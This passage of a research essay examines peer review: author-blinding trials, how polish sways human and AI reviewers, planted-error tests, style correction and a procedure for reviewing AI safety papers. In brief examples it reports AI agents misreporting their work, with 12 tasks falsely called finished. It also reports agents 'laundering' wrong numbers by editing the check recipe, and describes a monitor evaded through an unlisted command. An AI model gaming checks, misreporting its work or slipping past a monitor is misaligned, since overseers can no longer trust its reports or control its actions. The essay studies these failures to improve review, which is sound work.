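Measuring the last link would take a trial that varies the polish of safety papers while keeping their content the same. Neither Bowkis and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran one, but Bowkis and colleagues propose a project that could serve as a starting point. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them. Researchers could add sound papers, prepare a plain and a polished version of every paper, and assign specialists to one version at random. Because the researchers would know where the errors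 were, they could tell whether polish made specialists worse at finding them or only led them to rate every paper more favorably.

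## Trials of hiding the author from reviewers

A famous name persuaded mathematicians only when an argument left them in some doubt, and a reviewer with two hours for a long paper usually has many doubts. A journal can keep the name from influencing reviewers by hiding it. In *single-blind* review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows who the other is. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, cite a survey of 553 journals in 18 disciplines, of which 58% used double-blind review, 37% used single-blind review, and the rest revealed all the names.

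There is good evidence that seeing authors' names changes reviewers' verdicts, but very little that hiding the names makes those verdicts better. People often confuse these two claims.

### Published papers under unknown names

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious psychology departments, one from each of 12 leading American journals. They gave the articles invented authors and institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each one back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized the articles. The journals reviewed the remaining nine and rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws".

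The experiment had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their real authors' names, so the rejections could also be due to chance. The journals normally rejected 80% of submissions, and Armstrong (1982) points out in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* that eight rejections out of nine is not significantly different from that rate. If each paper had a 20% chance of being accepted at random, the probability of at least eight rejections out of nine would be 44%.

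But these papers had already been accepted once, and reviewing is not purely random. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two committees independently judged 882 NeurIPS submissions in 2021, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If psychology journals were that consistent, eight or more rejections would happen by chance only 2% of the time, but nobody knows how consistent they were. Armstrong thought bias was the best explanation, and wanted someone to repeat the experiment at journals that hide authors' names, where only chance could produce such a result.

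The articles might also have gone out of date, but no reviewer rejected one for adding nothing new. The invented institutions are another problem, because reviewers may distrust a "Center for Human Potential" more than they would an ordinary small university.

### Randomised trials

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied reviews of 500 papers submitted to a computer-science conference. Two reviewers of each paper could see who the authors were, and normally two others could not. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, the odds of a positive review from someone who saw the names were 1.63 times as high if an author was famous, 1.58 times if one came from a top university, and 2.10 times if one worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Having an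 author at one of those companies would raise a paper's chance of a positive review from 25% to 41%, for example.

The two groups of reviewers gave similar average scores, so the names seem to have changed which papers reviewers favoured but not how lenient they were overall.

These odds may be too high, because the measure of quality is rough. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.38 / 1.38 = 0.55. If famous authors write better papers, the analysis would wrongly attribute about 45% of that difference to their fame. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who saw names bid for fewer papers and favoured top institutions, so the two groups may have wanted papers for different reasons.

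A trial that uses a single manuscript avoids the first problem. Okike and colleagues invented a study about communication during surgery and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. They randomly assigned reviewers for an orthopaedic journal to see the names or not. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods higher, although the methods were identical.

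*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effect. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a research associate with 42 citations. They worked at the same institute and had not put the paper online. The editor of a finance journal invited over 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then showed Inoua's name, Smith's name or neither.

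| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, so the name affected judgments of soundness as well as importance. More experienced reviewers, as measured by citations, were no less affected.

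Two further groups learned the author's name from the invitation. Of those who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation listed Smith, 29% when it listed Inoua, and 31% when it listed no author. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were milder than those who found out later. As a result, ordinary single-blind review did not reliably hurt Inoua compared with full anonymity, though it still helped Smith a lot.

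A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and both of these trials used only one paper. Rebecca Blank's earlier experiment at the *American Economic Review*, which Largent and Snodgrass describe, covered two years of submissions. Hiding names made no significant difference to authors from the top departments or the lowest-ranked institutions. Authors from institutions ranked in between did worse when reviewers could not see their names, in some groups by more than seven percentage points.

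### Whether the verdicts improve

Huber and colleagues conclude that double-blind review is a "minimum requirement" for an unbiased process. Their experiment shows that reviewers treat the same paper differently depending on the author's name, which is a good reason to call single-blind review unfair. But it doesn't show which group of reviewers judged the paper best. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were right most often if the paper deserved publication, while those who saw Inoua's name were right most often if it deserved rejection. Finding out which group judged best would require a measure of the paper's quality that does not come from reviewers. Tomkins and colleagues took their measure from the blind reviewers, so it cannot show that blind reviewers are more accurate.

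Seeing authors' names can improve reviewers' verdicts if the names help predict whether a paper is sound. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers from well-known authors, of which 80 are sound, and 100 from unknown authors, of which 40 are sound. A reviewer correctly recognises 70% of sound papers and 70% of unsound ones. Without names, the reviewer should accept the papers that seem sound and reject the rest. With names, the reviewer should still do this for unknown authors but accept every paper by a well-known author, because even those that seem unsound have a 63% chance of being sound.

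| | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | 84 of 120 | 24 of 80 | 140 of 200 |
| Names shown | 108 of 120 | 38 of 80 | 150 of 200 |

With these invented figures, showing names produces 10 more correct verdicts but lets in 14 more unsound papers, all by well-known authors. If the two groups were equally reliable, with 60 sound papers each, showing names would reduce the correct verdicts from 140 to 130. Whether hiding names helps therefore depends on how well reputation predicts soundness and on which mistakes the journal most wants to avoid.

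Planted errors provide an independent measure of one part of a reviewer's work. Okike and colleagues put five subtle errors into their manuscript. According to the trial's registration, *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, they expected reviewers who saw the famous names to find fewer of them. Both groups found about the same number, but Okike says in an interview in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that reviewers found less than one error on average, which left little room for the names to lower the number. Godlee and colleagues, whose 1998 experiment Largent and Snodgrass describe, altered a paper to contain eight weaknesses and also found that hiding the authors made no difference to how many of them reviewers identified.

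In Okike's trial, reviewers who didn't know who had written a flawed paper rejected it more often than reviewers who did. But they rarely found the flaws, so they might have rejected a sound paper just as often.

Other trials measured the quality of the reviews. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a 1990 trial at a medical journal, reviews scored 3.5 out of 5 when authors' names were hidden and 3.1 when they were not. Two later trials, one at five biomedical journals and the other with 527 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, found no meaningful improvement. Largent and Snodgrass conclude that the effect on quality is negligible, because the studies that found no benefit generally had better designs. Even a clear improvement in quality would not show that hiding names leads to more accurate verdicts, since a good review can still reach the wrong one.

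Laband and Piette measured impact by later citations and found that double-blind review was better at identifying the articles that would have the most impact. Citations are independent of the reviewers, but people who cite a paper can see who wrote it, so a famous name may attract citations.

A more recent experiment suggests that inconsistency in reviewers' judgments matters as much as whether they see authors' names. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had reviewers judge 530 conference submissions both with and without the names. Single-blind reviewers, who saw the names, favoured papers with senior coauthors more than double-blind reviewers did. But the two systems agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, and the researchers attribute part of this disagreement to the inconsistency of human judgment, which hiding names cannot remove.

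### Guesses, preprints and missing information

In Okike's trial, the named authors had not written the paper, and Huber and colleagues kept theirs off the internet, so reviewers had little chance of identifying the authors. Ordinary journals hide authors less successfully. In the studies that Largent and Snodgrass review, 53% to 79% of reviewers did not identify the authors. At six psychology journals, 36% of reviewers correctly named an author. The figure was 26% after excluding cases where someone had left in the title page or a phrase like "in our earlier work".

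Software can also guess who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite a 2003 program that identified authors 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors who had published at least 100 papers. Hiding names may therefore work least well for prolific authors, whose names are the most likely to sway a reviewer.

If a paper is available as a preprint, reviewers don't have to guess who wrote it, because they can search for the title. This was a major reason the American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011. Huber and colleagues answer that anonymous papers still let reviewers choose not to know who wrote them. That seems right, and leaving the name off is more promising than asking reviewers to disregard a name they have seen, which mathematicians failed to do even when explicitly told to.

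Hiding the author can also remove information that a reviewer needs. Mebane argues in *Double-blind peer review is detrimental to scientific integrity* that the practice can obscure data and conceal who paid for the research, which makes bias harder to detect. An editor could disclose the funding without naming the authors, but it may be impossible to share the data without identifying them.

### When the author may be an AI system

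The philosophical paper *No Peeking* defines blinding as the removal of "task-irrelevant information". By this definition, whether to hide an AI system's part in a paper depends on whether knowing about it would help the reviewer judge the work.

ICLR's 2027 rules already require every submission to include a section on how the authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of these sections. In 61 papers, the authors had used AI at most for help with writing and similar tasks, while in 24, AI had done some of the research largely on its own. No authors reported working entirely without AI.

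They then took 150 of the papers, wrote up to nine versions of each that differed only in this section, and had six AI models review them. To save money, two of the models reviewed only four of the versions. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. Saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, significantly lowered the ratings from three of the six models, by up to half a point on a ten-point scale. All six gave lower ratings when the section said AI had done everything.

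Even small penalties can change decisions. In a simulated conference where one of these three models chose the best 27% of papers, disclosing an agent's work typically caused 8 to 18% of accepted papers to be rejected, beyond those a second review would have rejected anyway.

These figures describe AI reviewers, and Leysen and colleagues know of no test of whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating. The nearest evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Hazra and colleagues, people who were told that AI had written the abstract they were editing found it slightly less readable, but chance could explain the difference. In another experiment, machine-learning experts who knew which abstracts involved AI rated all the abstracts, including those written by people, higher than experts who had to guess.

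Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers should not see the statement disclosing AI use. They say reviewers should judge the data and the code the same way whether a professor, a student or an AI agent produced them, and should examine experiments they doubt instead of lowering the score. They also argue that a penalty encourages authors to understate what AI did, citing an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

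The argument for hiding the author works well when reviewers score work but less well when they check it for errors. A reviewer can't examine everything, and knowing how the work was produced helps them decide where to look. AI agents make some mistakes that people rarely do, such as choosing a file name that gives away a test. Reviewers of safety research also need to know if ten reassuring papers all came from one model, since the papers may share the same error. Hiding AI's role also doesn't leave readers neutral if they assume a person did the work. Lay readers were worst at telling sound comments from fallacious ones when a label put a human first.

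The model's name can sway a reviewer. One AI reviewer in the experiment by Leysen and colleagues lowered its average rating by 0.73 points when the named agent was ChatGPT, but by about 0.3 when it was Claude or Gemini. If authors instead described which tasks AI did and how they checked its work, reviewers would know where to look without being swayed by the name. The editor could keep the name on record and use it to look for errors shared between papers.

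Conferences could also ask reviewers to score a paper before they learn what AI did, and then to check for the errors that AI's role makes more likely. The WSDM trial offers some support for this order. The blind reviewers there learned the authors' names after submitting their scores and then changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had known the names from the start changed 32. Chance could explain the difference, so there is no sign that learning the names led many blind reviewers to revise their judgment. But nobody had asked them to use the names to look for errors, and a reviewer who finds an error after learning about AI's role should change the score.

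## Removing style from a text and making reviewers test its content

Reviewers who do not know who wrote a paper still see its prose, formatting and equations. An editor can try to remove these cues, or can leave the text alone and make reviewers test its claims. Removing a cue stops it from misleading reviewers, but does not help them find a flaw they would have missed anyway. Testing finds flaws, but mostly ones that can be pinpointed in the text, such as a wrong number.

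### Templates and tables of claims

A template makes every author answer the same questions in the same order, which makes omissions easier for reviewers to notice. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a medical trial each used an online form to assess nine items in one manuscript, including whether the authors had switched their main outcome. These first-time reviewers judged 6.39 items correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. The form explains only part of the difference, because the first-time reviewers had also taken a training module and the usual reviewers may have noticed gaps without mentioning them. The study measured how well people spot incomplete reporting, not whether they can tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

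An AI system can fill in every box of a template with plausible text, so a completed template could make a paper look careful even if the work was not. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* proposes a questionnaire in which authors state where in the manuscript each element of the design appears. A reviewer can check a page reference in seconds, but not a general assurance that the design was careful.

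An argument can be separated from its style by a table that sets each claim beside its evidence. This makes it harder to claim more than the results show. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write and check papers, tested its auditing agent with edits that overstated results. One changed "not significant at 20% noise" in an abstract to "significant at every noise rate". The new wording reads just as well, but the error would be easy to spot next to the result.

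Here is such a table for the invented honesty report discussed earlier, in which a model answered 990 of 1,000 questions the same way whether or not it had a reason to lie.

| Claim | Evidence | Would a dishonest model do worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers consistently | 990 of 1,000 pairs agree | Not necessarily |
| The model is honest | The same 990 pairs | Not if it tells the same lie twice |
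| The model reports its own work truthfully | 40 tasks, 12 falsely reported as finished | Yes, and this one did badly |

A reviewer should fill in the last column, because it matters most and an author has little reason to be candid in it.

### Reviewing methods before results

In results-blind review, reviewers judge the question and the methods without seeing what the study found. Some journals even decide whether to publish before the authors collect any data. Either way, a striking result can't make a weak test look better. A reviewer of the honesty report would have to decide whether matching answers are a good measure of honesty before seeing the 99% figure.

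This does not change the prose of the methods section, which can be as polished as any other. It also suits planned experiments better than exploratory work, in which researchers choose the next test after seeing the last result. An AI agent that can run an experiment in an hour can run it first and write the "plan" afterwards, so the editor would need a record showing that the plan came before the agent had access to the model.

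### Rewriting every paper in one style

The simplest change is to remove headings, bold type and bullet points, which a small program can do without altering a word. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared formatted and plain versions of the same answers. On 30 pairs, four of five AI judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people preferred it 57% of the time on average. Removing the formatting should therefore affect AI judges more than it affects people. Removing tables can do harm, because they help reviewers spot bad results.

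Rewording a text removes more of its style but can change its claim. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested this on 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, edited by three small commercial models. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. A model told to correct only the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which turned the student's reason into one in favour of the cars. It kept the conclusion against them but made it firmer by dropping "perhaps". Even edits that were supposed to be minimal increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%.

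The models had also received an expert's feedback on each draft, which may have invited changes to the content. Opinion essays also differ from technical papers, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But a safety paper often depends on the kind of words that this edit changed. For example, replacing "we did not detect deception" with "the model does not deceive" barely changes the style, but it turns a report of what the researchers found into a claim about how the model behaves.

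Scientific ideas seem to survive rewriting better. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas, including a plain one without rhetoric. People compared 40 of the plain versions with the originals and found that 38 (95%) preserved the scientific substance. With so few pairs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. In the editing experiment by Feld and colleagues, the papers' authors checked that the new wording kept their meaning. A conference could ask for the same check, though authors might then put the persuasive wording back.

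### When restyling does not help the judge

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether style explains why AI judges misgrade students' mathematics. They used 224 handwritten high-school exam solutions that experts had already marked. Even the best two of the four AI judges differed from the experts' scores by at least two points on more than a quarter of the solutions. When a second person marked 50 of the solutions, no score differed from the first expert's by that much.

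The researchers then took 72 solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded by at least two points, rewrote them in a standard format with the same logic, and had the model grade them again. It was still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them and gave exactly the right score to only 2.8%. Some of the improvement may not come from the new style, because the researchers had picked the model's worst errors, and regrading the originals might also have corrected a few.

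This experiment shows that a judge who cannot follow the reasoning gains little from a change of style. It does not show that polish is harmless, because it made rough work tidier, whereas a safety reviewer would want to make polished work plainer.

Ji and colleagues found something similar with AI judges, which gave the higher score to the idea with more substance in only 50% of comparisons (ties counted as failures). Telling the judges to allow for style raised this to 55%. Adding a separate model, trained to describe an idea's style and warn the judge about it, raised it to 76%. With that model's help, the judges also preferred a strong idea in plain prose to a weak one in persuasive prose 90% of the time, up from 55%. But changing only the style still moved their scores almost as much as before (0.50 points on average, down from 0.57). The extra model seems to have made the judges better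 at recognising substance without making them much less sensitive to style.

With AI agents, a judge can sometimes ignore the prose. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review simulations in which language models play the members of a society. They warn that believable dialogue does not show that the agents decide as people do, and ask researchers to evaluate the agents' behaviour and the overall outcomes. One way is to give the judge the recorded actions without the agents' narrative. In the honesty report, the log would list 12 unfinished tasks however the model had described them. The judge would still need to know which actions matter. Taillandier and colleagues also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has validated. Deleting the narrative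 would not remove this problem, which resembles mathiness.

### Correcting for style with statistics

Public rankings of chatbots leave the answers as they are and correct the votes afterwards. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the correction. It assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + Σ (weight × style difference).

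The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. The style features are an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold passages it has. LMSYS calculates the difference in each feature as (A − B)/(A + B), then rescales it so that the features are comparable. A computer finds the strengths and weights that best fit all the votes. The weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type.

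Suppose model A is slightly weaker than model B, by 0.10. A's answer has 500 tokens and B's has 300, so the length difference is 200/800 = 0.25. Suppose this becomes 1 after rescaling, and that A is also one unit ahead on each kind of formatting. Then

log-odds = −0.10 + 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.223,

which gives A a 56% chance of winning. If the two answers had the same length and formatting, only the −0.10 would remain, and A would win 48% of the time. The raw votes put A ahead, while the corrected ranking puts B ahead. In the real ranking, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

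As LMSYS points out, this analysis is observational. A model that shows its reasoning may write longer answers and get more of them right, and the correction would then wrongly treat part of its quality as style. The analysis also covers only the features that researchers chose to count. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to an AI judge by predicting which answer it would prefer if both were equally long. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But human voters can miss the same errors as the judge, and an error they miss counts in the model's favour both before and after the correction.

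Peer review could use only part of the method, because the method needs many comparisons per model and a paper gets only a handful of reviews. A conference could estimate from thousands of papers how much length or formatting raises scores on average, but adjusting a single paper's score by that average would penalise a paper that is long because its argument needs the space.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

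An editor can learn how far to trust a favourable review by giving reviewers papers with known errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, one journal inserted nine major errors into each of three published trials and invited 607 reviewers to assess them. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, or 29%.

Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of containing one serious error, and a reviewer who never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the reviewer's detection rate is 29%, the chance that the paper contains the error falls only to

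0.5 × 0.71 / (0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5) ≈ 42%.

If a paper has a 50% chance of containing an error and reviewers detect 71% of errors, a clean report lowers that chance to 22%. An editor who knows the detection rate can decide whether a clean report is enough or the paper needs another check. This assumes that real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones used to measure the rate.

Getting reviewers to catch more errors is not easy. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on review quality, although the estimate was imprecise. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* mentions a self-taught course that helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit had disappeared after six months. Warning reviewers that some of their papers contain planted errors might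 make them look harder, and would take little effort to try.

AI reviewers do much better on such tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Templates are best at catching omissions, because a box stays empty when information is missing.

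The low price does not include the time a person spends reading the output. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about 102 minutes to go through the comments on one paper. *Impact of interventions* reports a similar time for an entire human review (109 to 117 minutes in one trial).

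In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning, and included clean copies to measure false alarms. The best system in each field found 71% and 81% of the errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of definite objections to the clean copies were false. But the planted errors were mistakes such as a flipped sign, a misquoted source or a contradiction between the abstract and the results. The study deliberately left out broader judgments, such as how significant a paper is. Judging whether an honesty test measures honesty is closer to those broader judgments.

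### Collections of annotated flaws

A reviewer might reject a flawed paper for its poor grammar without finding the flaw, and would then accept a polished paper with the same mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides five sets of long solutions in which experts have marked the errors and often explained them. Researchers can use these annotations to test whether a judge objects to the right step.

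The collection pairs a correct solution with a deliberately deceptive one for each of 191 difficult science questions. Specialists rewrote most of the deceptive solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Such errors are closer to what a safety reviewer might face than a swapped digit is.

Such collections take a lot of expert time to build, and their labels are not always certain. Clinicians took a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians gave the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable. If researchers instead plant an error in a sound text, they know what is wrong with it.

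### Rerunning code and recomputing numbers

The prose around a result does not affect a program that recomputes it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without tools for running code and looking up papers. On the astrophysics papers, the tools raised its detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91% and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. They did not help with general problems such as inconsistencies between methods and results (58% without, 56% with). The researchers' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already been trained on the literature.

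Authors must not control the checks on their own work. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), each number in an AI-written paper has a recipe for recomputing it from the data. The researchers tested the method by planting wrong numbers and recording what the writing agents did with them. One possible outcome was "laundered", meaning that the agent kept the wrong number and changed the recipe so that the check passed. A reviewer should therefore run a copy of the code and recipes that the author can no longer edit.

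Reproducing a whole paper can take AI agents many hours, and even a perfect rerun would not reveal the flaw in the honesty report.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean checks whether a theorem holds, regardless of the author's prose or reputation, but it doesn't check whether the theorem means what its wording suggests. Suppose a paper claims to prove that a monitor blocks every harmful action an AI agent can take, but the formal version defines "harmful action" as any of 50 listed commands. The proof that the monitor blocks those 50 is valid, but an agent might still do the same damage with a command that isn't on the list, and the word "harmful" makes the theorem sound as though it covers that case.

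Assumptions can also contradict each other without anyone noticing, in which case any conclusion follows from them. Reviewers can check for this by asking for one concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions. They then have to compare the formal statement with the English one, and the English one with the safety claim. Both steps take much less time than reading forty pages of proofs, so a reviewer with two hours could spend almost all of it on whether the theorem matters.

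### Comparing the remedies

| Procedure | What it removes or tests | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Gaps in reporting | Filling in and reading the form | Reviewers judged more items correctly in medical trials |
| Results-blind review | The appeal of a striking result | An extra round of review | For safety papers, only the argument for it |
| Neutral rewriting | Tone, jargon, formatting | Checking that the meaning survived | Can change meaning; helped an AI judge little |
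| Statistical correction | Style features someone has counted | Thousands of votes | Changes rankings, but observational |
| Planted errors | The reviewer's detection rate | Making errors and reviewing extra papers | People found 29% in one trial, the best AI systems 71–81% in others |
| Rerunning code | Whether the numbers follow from the data | Minutes to many hours of computing | AI found more numerical errors with tools |
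| Machine-checked proof | Every step of a proof | Writing the proof formally | Conclusive for the formal statement only |

The detection rates come from different papers and different errors, so they do not measure how far AI reviewers are ahead of people.

### A procedure for one safety paper

These steps could be combined for a paper like the honesty report.

1. The authors list each claim with the file or page that supports it. Forms have helped reviewers notice poor reporting in medicine, but a list of claims for safety arguments is untested.
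2. A reviewer reads only the methods, without the authors' names, and writes down how a dishonest model would score. This is untested on safety papers, though explaining things themselves roughly halved the effect of jargon on lay readers.
3. Software reruns a locked copy of the code, recomputes the numbers, looks up the citations and checks any formal proofs. Researchers have tested most of these checks on planted errors in other fields.
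4. A second reviewer gets the results with decorative formatting removed but the wording and data tables intact, and decides for each claim whether the evidence supports it. Whether this makes human reviewers more accurate is untested.
5. The editor gives both reviewers another paper that contains a planted flaw, such as a test that does not measure what it claims to. Journals have measured reviewers this way, but the flaws that matter most in safety papers are untested.
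6. The editor uses the detection rates to decide how much a report of "no errors found" should count. The arithmetic is simple, but its use in real decisions is untested.

An editor with time for only one of these should probably choose the second, because the honesty report would pass all the automated checks.
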